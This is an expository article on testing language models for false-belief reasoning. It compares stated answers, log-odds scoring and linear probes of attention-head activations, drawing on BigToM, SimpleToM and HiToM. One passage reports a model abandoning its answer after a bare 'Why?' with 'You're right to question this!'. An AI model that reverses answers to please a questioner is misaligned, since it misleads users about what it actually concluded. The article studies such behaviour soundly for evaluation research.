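# Mismatches between the beliefs language models track internally and the belief answers they give

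## Belief tests and what can be measured inside a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Psychologists test the attribution of beliefs, one part of this ability, with stories in which a character misses something the listener knows about. Researchers now give the same kind of story to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time.

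Researchers testing whether a person can track someone else's beliefs rely mostly on the person's answers. When they can inspect a language model's inner workings, they can also record the numbers it computes while processing a story and check whether those numbers vary with what a character believes. The model may answer wrongly even though the numbers encode the right belief, or answer correctly even though researchers find no trace of the belief in them. Judging whether the model can attribute beliefs requires deciding how much each kind of mismatch counts, which takes some familiarity with the tests and with how the model works.

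### One story in two versions

In one belief test, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's order. While she is busy with something else, a coworker who didn't hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story ends by stating either that Noor sees the swap or that she doesn't. The question is then whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk.

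Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues produced this story and many others by having GPT-4 fill in a template, as described in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). The template has slots for what the character wants, does and believes, and for an event that changes the situation. Their benchmark, BigToM, combines 200 filled-in templates with 25 conditions, for a total of 5,000 items.

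When Noor does not see the swap, the story and question form a *false-belief item*. The correct answer is oat milk, because she poured oat milk and has no reason to think it changed, even though the pitcher now holds almond milk. When she does see the swap, they form a *true-belief item*, and the correct answer is almond milk, which is what the pitcher actually holds.

The design is much older than language models. In the task that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves. His mother moves it to a green cupboard, and the child listening has to work out where Maxi will look. In the true-belief control, Maxi watches his mother move it. Before about age four, children systematically fail the false-belief version and pass the control, according to *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to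 Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?*

A listener who simply reported reality would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model ignores Noor and always names what the pitcher actually holds. It answers "almond milk" both times, which is correct if she saw the swap and wrong if she didn't. So a right answer on the true-belief item is weak evidence that the model kept track of anyone's belief. The false-belief item on its own has the opposite weakness, since a model that always names the original milk will pass it. Researchers therefore score the pair:

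| Way of answering | True-belief item (Noor sees) | False-belief item (Noor does not see) | Both-correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name what the pitcher holds now | right | wrong | 0% |
| Name what the pitcher held first | wrong | right | 0% |
| Pick one of the two options at random | right half the time | right half the time | 25% |
| Name what Noor has reason to believe | right | right | 100% |

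The *both-correct score* is the share of story pairs on which the model gets both versions right. Accuracy over all items would be 50% for each of the top three rows, so a model that always reports reality would score the same as one that guesses.

A model could get a perfect both-correct score by following a simple rule about wording. The two versions of the Noor story differ by a couple of words, so the rule "if the text contains *does not see*, name the old contents; otherwise name the new contents" would get every such pair right. BigToM includes a control condition that catches some rules of this sort. It replaces the swap with an event that doesn't affect the milk (a musician starts playing while Noor makes the latte), so Noor should still believe the milk is oat milk whether or not she notices the music. A model that switches to the other option whenever Noor sees something will answer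 incorrectly when she notices the music.

Some versions of the story also include the sentence "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk" before the swap. This sentence contains the correct false-belief answer almost word for word, so a model could copy it. Gandhi and colleagues wrote versions with and without the sentence, partly to test whether it biases the answers.

A tester can also ask what Noor will do next. Her action depends on both her belief and her wish to serve oat milk, so someone who identifies her belief correctly may still make a mistake in combining the two. With children, testers often check first that the child has followed the story. In a true-belief task in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, a father moves his daughter Sarah's toy while she watches. Before the belief question, the child being tested has to say where Sarah put the toy, whether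 she watched her father move it, and where he moved it. A child who gets any of these wrong hears the story again.

### Two labels for one statement

Researchers who look inside a model often use the story in a different form. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) replaced the question after the story with a statement, either "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" or the same sentence with oat milk. They gave each statement two labels. The *protagonist label* records whether Noor believes the statement, and the *oracle label* records whether it is true in the story.

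| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor does not see the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | protagonist: true; oracle: true | protagonist: false; oracle: true |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | protagonist: false; oracle: false | protagonist: true; oracle: false |

In the true-belief story, the labels for Noor's view and for the facts always agree, so anything in the model that varies with Noor's view varies just as well with the facts. In the false-belief story, the labels are always opposite, so a perfect detector of the facts looks like a perfect detector of Noor's view once its output is reversed. Only the full set of four combinations can distinguish the two, because the labels then agree exactly half the time and knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other.

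### Activations, layers and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

Each layer computes something from the list at a token's position and adds the result back to that list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. If $h_0$ is the token's initial list and there are $L$ layers, the list at the end is

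$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the two parts of layer $\ell$ add. The term $a_\ell$ comes from the *attention heads*, small units that work in parallel and carry information from one token's position to another's. The term $m_\ell$ comes from a block called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the usual division of labour: heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Those scores determine whether the answer begins with "oat" or "almond".

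A model's *activations* are all the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Its weights, by contrast, are fixed after training and are the same for every story. Researchers look for Noor's belief in the activations, either in the residual stream or in the output of individual heads.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the standard design, in which attention heads can read only from the current position and earlier ones. The two versions of the Noor story are identical up to the last sentence, so the activations at those earlier positions are identical too. Any difference that reflects what Noor saw must arise at the words "sees" or "does not see", or later. This restriction also helps explain why researchers so often examine the last token, the only position from which heads can read the whole text. Zhu and colleagues, for example, recorded the activations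 of every attention head at the final token of story plus statement.

Researchers can use these recordings to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label, such as the protagonist label, from the activations. They can also carry out an *intervention*, changing the activations during a run to see whether the answer changes. *Steering* adds a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations. *Patching* replaces some activations with those from a run on another input. For example, researchers could run the model on the story in which Noor sees the swap, copy the activations from one layer at the last token, and paste them into a run on the story in which she doesn't. If the answer changes from oat milk to almond milk, the copied activations affect the answer.

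In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the false-belief story about Maxi's chocolate to distinguish three kinds of evidence. Scoring the model's answer gives behavioural evidence. Decoding from the model's internal activations where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is, gives evidence about representation. Changing the encoded belief from the blue cupboard to the green one, and finding that the answer changes to match, gives evidence about mechanism, which they consider the strongest kind.

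A probe can decode information from the residual stream that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. In a large model, the stream at one position may hold tens of thousands of numbers, while a single head works with a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact, and that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. A head could therefore write information about Noor's belief that a probe can decode, while the components that determine the answer read from other parts of the stream. *Internal tracking* means only that the activations contain information that varies correctly with the character's belief, whether or not the answer depends on it.

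### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have long dealt with a similar gap in people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of the language in actual situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker with no memory limits, lapses of attention or slips. Recordings of real speech contain many false starts and changes of plan. Chomsky added that speakers can be wrong about what they know, so asking them isn't enough to establish their competence.

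People can fail at a task even when they have the knowledge it requires. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" but still knows how to conjugate the verb. In contrast, a person who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use two students to illustrate mismatches between competence and performance. One knows the material but panics in the exam and fails, which is *competence without performance*. The other knows nothing but passes by cheating, which is *performance without competence*. They argue that researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to cases like the second, and are quick to question whether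 a success shows competence but slow to question whether a failure shows a lack of it.

Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without the word "knows", because saying that a machine knows something invites objections. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Whether a system counts as competent therefore depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal. For a student taking an exam, ideal conditions could include being calm but not having the textbook.

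A person can fail a belief test even if they understand what the character believes. A child may answer wrongly because the wording of the question confuses her, as van Duijn and colleagues note. Listeners who know where the object really is also have to set that knowledge aside before they answer, so they might work out the character's belief correctly and still give the real location. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* contrasts such a task with one in which participants do not know where the object is and so have less to suppress.

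### Four possible outcomes

For a language model, researchers can score the stated answer and the internal tracking separately. In the false-belief version of the Noor story, the answer is right if it is oat milk, and the tracking is right if the activations indicate that Noor believes in oat milk. (One story cannot show that anything *varies* with belief, so tracking is strictly a claim about many stories, of which this is one case.) That leaves four combinations:

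| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking right** | The activations carry Noor's belief and the model answers "oat milk" | Mismatch: *right tracking, wrong answer*. The activations carry Noor's belief and the model answers "almond milk" |
| **Tracking wrong or missing** | Mismatch: *right answer, missing tracking*. The model answers "oat milk" but its activations do not carry Noor's belief | The activations do not carry Noor's belief and the model answers "almond milk" |

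Tracking differs from competence, so the top right cell does not necessarily correspond to the panicking student, or the bottom left to the cheat. Each mismatch is evidence that still needs interpreting.

A probe may correctly recover Noor's belief from a model that gives the wrong answer about it. The story contains the words "does not see", which together with the rest of the text determine what Noor believes. It would not be surprising if some information from those words reached the last token in a form that a probe could exploit, even in a model that makes no use of it. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature from a large network even if the feature contributes little to what the network does. The panicking student's knowledge would have produced the right answer if she had stayed calm, but a successful probe does not establish anything comparable about the model.

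Researchers may also fail to find belief tracking in a model that has it, because they looked in the wrong place or for the wrong kind of pattern. Barez and colleagues caution that a structure found for some concept may be only one of several that the model uses for it. If so, a search can find nothing even though the model represents the belief in another layer, or in a form that a simple classifier misses. Competence should also hold across a range of cases, and a model might track Noor's belief about milk but not Maxi's belief about chocolate.

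The cells where tracking and answer agree also need careful interpretation. Both can be right without being connected, for instance if the answer comes from the "does not see" rule and the model doesn't use the belief information elsewhere in its residual stream. A model that gets both wrong may only have failed to follow the story. Testers check for this in children by asking where Sarah put her toy.

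## Establishing what the model's answer is

Suppose a model answers "almond milk" in the story where Noor misses the swap. The answer is wrong, but possibly only because of how the tester asked. The same model might answer "oat milk" if the tester didn't list options, or let it reason before answering. In that case it's too early to look for a conflict between the answer and the internal tracking, because the tester hasn't yet established what the model's answer is.

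The tester decides how to read off the answer, which version of the model to use, whether to let it reason in writing, and whether to ask about a belief or about the action that follows from it. Each decision can change the score a lot.

### Replies, options and probabilities

A tester can let the model reply in its own words or have it pick from listed options. Without asking for a reply, the tester can also end the text at "Noor believes the pitcher contains" and compare the probabilities the model gives to "oat" and "almond" as the next word.

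Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used the third method on 41 models whose weights are public. As in the Maxi story, someone moves an object from a start location to an end location while the main character is present or away. The score is the log-odds of the two locations, which *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives as

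$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}$$

A positive value counts as correct on a false-belief item, and a value of zero or below counts as correct on a true-belief item. Guessing would get 50% of items right. The 41 models in the sample averaged 56.4%, and the best got 74.5%. People who completed the same sentences got about 82.7%.

Scoring only whether the log-odds are above or below zero can hide a model's sensitivity to what the character knows. Suppose a model's log-odds are 3 when the character was away during the move and 1 when she was present. The model correctly leans less towards the start location when she saw the move, but it still prefers that location and so fails the true-belief item. Trott and colleagues therefore also tested whether each model's log-odds shifted with what the character knew. They found a reliable shift in 14 of the 41 models, always in the right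 direction. Log-odds also leave out every word except the two options. If a model puts 95% of its probability on other words, the score depends entirely on how it divides the remaining 5%.

A language model's probabilities can disagree with its replies. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, demonstrated this mainly with grammar. A tester can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare its probabilities for "are" and "is", or put the same fragment inside a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would produce identical probabilities in both cases. The six models in the study, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, did not. Direct probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the questions, and the two measures agreed less as the question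 moved further from plain word prediction.

Hu and Levy explain the difference by noting that the question tests two abilities together. The model needs the grammatical generalisation, and it also needs to report the result of applying it. A wrong reply may come from a failure to report, so they conclude that failures on such questions can't establish that a model lacks the generalisation. They then propose a place for the competence–performance distinction in language models: competence would be the information in the model's probabilities over strings of words, and performance would be its behaviour when prompted. (They are answering the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence.)

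This proposal suits grammar better than belief. Knowing that "are" is likelier than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" is close to being the grammatical knowledge under test. The probability of "oat" after "Noor believes the pitcher contains" may depend on Noor's belief, but it may also depend on which milk the story mentioned last. "What does Noor believe is in the pitcher?" is a question about the story, not about the model's own word predictions, so the extra burden that Hu and Levy identify is smaller. They tested no belief items. Their caution about failed replies still applies, but a model's string probabilities are also outputs, computed at the end of the run. If they favour "oat" while the written reply is "almond milk", two outputs disagree, and the model has no single stated answer on that item.

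Listing the answer options also changes results. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the options from HiToM, a benchmark with up to four levels of nested belief (where does Ann think Ben thinks the pumpkin is?). The score of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with its reasoning mode on but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with it off. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, models given a list of options tended to look for a justification for each one instead of working out the answer from the story.

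Two teams tested the same two models on the same stories but used different methods to read the models' answers. The stories come from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024). In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it at the supermarket and carries it to the cashier. The benchmark asks whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould (mental state), whether she will pay for the chips or report them (behaviour), and whether paying for them was reasonable (judgment). Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Gu and colleagues had the models generate an answer. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) instead computed the probability of each option's text and took the more probable one as the model's answer.

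| Model and question | Generated answer (Gu and colleagues) | More probable option (Saxena and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mental state | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour | 38.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judgment | 54.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mental state | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, behaviour | 25.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, judgment | 23.4% | 74.0% |

Qwen's judgment score is far below chance in one column and far above it in the other. The teams' prompts also differed, so the scoring method may not account for all of the difference. The second method adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an option. It is known to favour short options, because each extra token can only lower the total.

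### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and answer questions. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), this further training can determine whether a model passes a belief test at all. On stories about what one character believes about another's false belief, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% and the tuned version 94%. Base models failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters, by giving the object's true colour. Tuned models began to pass between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

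Both versions of Qwen2.5-7B got the same stories, so a flaw in the stories can't explain the difference. The paper treats the difference as a limit on what base models display and leaves open whether they lack the underlying computation. Tuning might have taught the model to work out nested beliefs, or only to give an answer it could already work out.

Trott and colleagues found no such effect on their simpler stories. After they accounted for model size, instruction tuning did not significantly predict accuracy, and the base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the best performers, along with its tuned variants. The two results are compatible because the earlier one concerns beliefs about beliefs, while theirs concerns a single character's belief about an object. But a researcher can't assume that findings from a base model hold for its tuned version, or the reverse. Probing the base model and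 scoring the tuned version's answers could produce an apparent mismatch that neither model has.

### With and without written reasoning

Reasoning models are trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning now makes little difference on the classic stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested Claude with its thinking mode on and off, along with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. All of them, including Claude without thinking, got full marks on basic false-belief stories. Only Grok 3 mini erred on the stories about beliefs about beliefs, where it merged what two characters knew.

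Thinking mode mattered more on 14 new items with small changes that should alter the answer, such as a container that turns out to be transparent. With thinking on, Claude got full marks on ten items and none on the other four. With thinking off, it got full marks on four of those ten and half marks on the other six. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model find answers more reliably and probably adds no new kind of ability. Fourteen items are too few to measure how much thinking helps.

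Gong and colleagues compared nine models on three larger benchmarks and found less favourable results. Reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results on HiToM were mixed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9%, compared with 69.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a reasoning phase, but turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's score from 58.6% to 68.0%. More reasoning could also lower scores, as with OpenAI's o3, which got 83.8% on HiToM at the lowest effort setting and 69.3% at the highest.

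DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM are concentrated in replies of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues interpret this as long reasoning collapsing, but some of these replies may have been cut off before the model gave an answer. The team limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is about 8,000 characters of English text at roughly four characters per token. Truncation could also explain why Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when they ended its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. If hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, truncation could have affected o3 as well.

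Switching reasoning on also changes which questions a model gets right. Qwen3-32B was tested on HiToM's most deeply nested questions with the same weights in both modes. It answered 58 correctly in both, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. So 88 of the 146 questions it got right in at least one mode would count as errors in the other.

In some of the remaining errors, models attribute a false belief to a character who would see the truth, which is the opposite of the familiar error of reporting reality. In one of de Haan and colleagues' altered stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is at school Lin moves it to the suitcase. Unlike in the classic story, the flower is meant to be in plain view when Adu returns. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Every model scored zero on both questions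 about this story. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the scene, though over-learning the classic plot would produce the same answer.

Older benchmark results from Kim and colleagues (2025), which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, show a similar tendency on a larger scale. On a reworded set of object-moving stories, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of true-belief questions. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, showed the reverse pattern, with 38.5% correct on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief questions. If the items formed matched pairs, o1-preview could have answered both questions correctly in at most 36% of pairs.

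Models also make errors when they have the correct facts of the story. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) examines PDDL-MIND, a method that builds a symbolic record of the story's events and states for a language model to use. The paper reports a manual check of 40 failures, which traced 13 to a wrong or incomplete record. In the other 27, the record was correct, but the model still made a mistake about a belief or about what would have happened otherwise.

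A model's written reasoning sometimes contains the right belief but ends in the wrong answer. In another story from de Haan and colleagues, a friend tells Jake that a shoe box contains toys and that he should ignore its "nike shoes" label. Jake believes him. DeepSeek-R1 had to judge whether it is true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, is delighted to find the box. It worked out that Jake knows there are toys inside and so shouldn't be delighted. But it then misread the question, treating the statement it was supposed to judge as a fact from the story, and answered "True".

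A follow-up question can also reverse an answer. In one example, Jake himself puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude, run without thinking, answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. Asked "Why?", it switched to toys and explained that Jake had just put them there. Claude may have been able to work out the belief all along, but it may also have taken the question as a hint that it was wrong, since its second reply began "You're right to question this!" A tester would need to ask "Why?" after correct answers as well, to see how often those change.

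This reasoning is text that the model outputs, and some companies show only a summary of it, so it does not count as internal tracking. A conflict between the reasoning and the final answer is another conflict between two outputs, but it gives researchers a good reason to look at the activations on that item.

### Asking about the belief or about the action

On SimpleToM, questions about what a character will do are usually much harder for models than questions about what the character knows. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, and many that almost always recognised the character's ignorance failed to take it into account when predicting what the character would do. GPT-5, since superseded, scored 98.5% on questions about mental state, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgment.

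In one of their examples, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Asked to think step by step, it gave the same answer and described what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake. It never considered whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

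Changing the prompt fixes many such errors. When Gu and colleagues put the mental-state question and the model's answer to it before the behaviour question, GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score to 62.8% but did not help Llama-3.1-405B.

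Saxena and colleagues used SimpleToM to ask what a repair of this kind reveals. They set out two hypotheses. Under *capacity limitation*, the model lacks some of the reasoning needed to get from a recognised mental state to a prediction. Under *latent competence*, it has the relevant social knowledge but doesn't apply it consistently under standard conditions. They then gave three models several kinds of help, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

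| Help given | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 100.0% | 32.7% | 38.3% |
| Reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| One answered example in the prompt | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Test-time training | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

Test-time training adjusts the model before each test question. It trains a small set of added weights for three steps on an answered behaviour question from a similar scenario, to make that question's correct option more probable. The adjustment is discarded before the next test question. Training on the example's story without its answer barely changed Llama's overall score (51.5% to 51.7%), whereas training on the answer raised it to 54.2%.

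With 1,147 questions of each type, the rise from 28.9% to 69.7% is far too large to be noise, and most of it comes from the reminder. The rise shows that the unaided score understates what Llama can achieve. Saxena and colleagues warn, however, that it does not establish that the model had already encoded all the knowledge it needed. The reminder supplies part of the solution, because it puts the character's ignorance next to the question and signals that it matters. An answered example may teach the model which kind of option to choose. Llama's judgment score dropped from 26.2% to 14.0% with such an example, which is hard to explain if the example generally helped the model use social knowledge it already had.

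Errors that persist when a model is given help don't prove that it lacks the ability to answer correctly, either. In DynToM, another benchmark in the study, models answer questions about how characters' mental states change over five scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states for every scene, but Llama's overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%. They don't take this as proof of a capacity limit, since a different kind of help might have worked.

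Another weakness of SimpleToM is that the main character is unaware in every story, so "no" is always the right answer about awareness and "reasonable" is always the right judgment. Without true-belief versions, the test can't detect a model that gives the same answer regardless of the story. GPT-oss-20B scored 100% on mental state and 3.1% on judgment, so it chose "not reasonable" almost every time. A bias towards negative answers could produce both scores. Llama's 99.4% may reflect real recognition, but the evidence would be stronger if Llama also said "yes" in a version where Mary had looked inside the can.

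Even if the recognition is real, 99.4% and 28.9% are both scores for stated answers. Llama's answer about Mary's behaviour doesn't fit its answer about her awareness, but this mismatch doesn't establish what the activations contain when Llama gets the behaviour question wrong. Llama might encode Mary's ignorance on both questions and use it only on the awareness question, or it might work out her ignorance only when the question mentions awareness. Distinguishing these possibilities requires recording activations during the behaviour question, or changing them to see whether the answer changes too.

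Other tests of action require further abilities. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had small vision-language models guide or mislead another agent through movement, gaze and speech. Most of the models could not even produce consistent directional signals. Even in a one-sentence completion, both models and people give more false-belief answers when the verb is "thinks" than when it is "looks for".

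### A procedure for recording the stated answer

1. Choose one version of the model, and use it for both the answers and the activations.
2. Give it matched true-belief and false-belief items, and vary the order of any options and of the locations in the story.
3. Collect a free reply and the probabilities of fixed completions for every item. Keep the log-odds as well as the verdict of right or wrong.
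4. Run the items with written reasoning off and, if the model allows it, on. Set a generous output limit, and mark a reply that stops early as missing instead of wrong.
5. Take the answer to the belief question as the stated answer about the belief. Record answers about actions separately.
6. Try reminders and worked examples only after this, and label the results as assisted answers.
7. Call an answer wrong if the error persists across the unassisted formats. If the formats disagree, record the item as unsettled and note which format gave which answer.

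## Measuring belief tracking with probes

After recording the model's stated answer, a researcher can test whether anything in its activations varies correctly with the character's belief, usually by training a probe. Probes are easy to train, but their accuracy is harder to interpret because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with belief.

### How to build a belief probe

Zhu and colleagues built their probes from BigToM stories and the model Mistral-7B-Instruct. For the story about Noor, the procedure goes like this:

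1. Pair each version of the story with each of the two belief statements, which gives four texts.
2. Give each text a protagonist label $y_p$ and an oracle label $y_o$, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
3. Run the model on each text, without a question or instruction, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. Mistral-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each text gives 1,024 lists of 128 numbers.
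4. Do the same for many stories, and set some aside for testing.
5. For each head and each label, fit a logistic regression to the training texts.
6. Count how often it predicts the label correctly on the texts set aside.

If $x$ is the list of numbers from one head, the logistic regression estimates the probability that the statement is true as

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

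where $w$ is a list of 128 weights and $b$ is a single number. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy over the $N$ training texts,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\big]$$

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. A probe of this kind is *linear*: it puts one flat boundary through the space of activations and predicts "true" on one side and "false" on the other.

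Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict both labels at once. Each of the four texts then has its own class: both labels true, both false, only the protagonist label true, or only the oracle label true. This probe has a separate set of weights for each class $k$ and turns the four scores into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot x + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}}$$

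### Results on Mistral-7B

Many of Mistral's heads let a probe predict the oracle label accurately. On the protagonist label, most heads did no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% on the validation texts. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the training on 100 random splits of the data, which gave slightly lower averages for the protagonist label:

| Label | Chance | Ten best heads (average accuracy) | Best head, true-belief stories | Best head, false-belief stories | Layers of the ten best heads |
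|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50% | 97.1–97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 13–15 |
| Protagonist | 50% | 76.5–78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% | 10 |
| Joint | 25% | 77.9–79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 12–16 |

The protagonist label is harder to predict because it depends on both whether the statement matches what the pitcher really holds and whether Noor saw the swap. A matching statement is true for her if she saw the swap and false if she didn't. Knowing only one of these facts doesn't help, since half of the "does not see" texts are labeled "true" and half are labeled "false".

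If a head encodes both facts separately, the four texts can be pictured as the corners of a square, with one fact varying along each axis. The two texts that are true for Noor lie at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. The best line gets three corners right, so a linear probe on this head could reach at most 75% accuracy. It would usually do worse, because the best logistic fit to balanced data of this kind gives every text a probability of one half.

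The ten best heads beat that ceiling by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. (Zhu and colleagues tested them against a baseline of 75%, and all ten passed.) This is modest evidence that a few heads at least partly combine what happened to the milk with what Noor saw.

The joint probe is weaker evidence, although its accuracy of 79% against a chance level of 25% looks more impressive. It only has to distinguish the four combinations of the two facts, which a linear probe can do even if the head encodes each fact separately. A joint probe could therefore be perfectly accurate on a head that doesn't encode what Noor believes. This also matters for the steering experiments, because Zhu and colleagues took their most effective steering direction from the joint probe.

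A similar pattern appeared in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, and on ToMi, a benchmark in which characters leave the room before someone moves an object. The heads that did well on BigToM also tended to do well on ToMi, and their accuracies on the two had a correlation of 0.86. That comparison used joint probes, so it has the same weakness.

### Size, fine-tuning and prompt changes

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 12 models. Six were Llama-2 models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, each size in a base and a chat version. The other six were Pythia models, five base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and one fine-tuned model. They probed the residual stream at the last token, layer by layer, rather than individual heads.

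Probe accuracy on the oracle label quickly approached 100% and was already 95% for the smallest Pythia model. Accuracy on the protagonist label was low in the early layers and rose in the middle ones, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B. The Pythia-12B result is well below 75%, so it gives little reason to think this model combines the two facts.

Larger models generally gave better probes, and fine-tuning mattered even more for the smaller ones. It raised probe accuracy by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B and 26 points in Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference in Llama-2-70B. Bortoletto and colleagues describe accuracy as growing logarithmically with size in base models and linearly in Llama-2's chat versions, though each Llama-2 curve is based on only three models.

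Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether fine-tuning teaches it to work out beliefs or only to express them. The gains from fine-tuning in these two smaller models are relevant because tuning changed what a probe could recover from their activations. If a tuned model succeeds where its base model fails, researchers therefore can't assume that the base model was already tracking beliefs internally.

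Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompts in four ways that leave the correct labels as they were:

| Change | Effect on protagonist accuracy (Llama-2) |
|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the belief statement | Generally lower |
| A second belief statement, taken from another story | Lower in all models |
| A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | Generally lower, though the researchers expected it to help |
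| A sentence giving the character's initial belief | Higher |

Oracle accuracy stayed high throughout, falling only to about 95% with the extra statement. Van Duijn and colleagues take this to mean that the brittleness in models' answers extends to their representations of other people's beliefs.

A lower probe score can also mean that the information has moved to another token or now takes a form the probe doesn't fit. Training a new probe on the changed prompts and trying other layers and tokens would help distinguish these explanations from a real loss of tracking. The improvement in the last row is ambiguous too, because the added sentence nearly repeats one of the belief statements.

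### How a probe can mislead

**Picking the best of many heads can inflate its score.** If none of Mistral's 1,024 heads carried any information about Noor's belief and each probe were tested on 100 texts, the scores would vary around 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best would score about 66% if the probes were independent. Chance can't produce 80% by itself, but it can add a few points. This may be why heads that exceeded 80% in one analysis averaged less than 79% over many splits.

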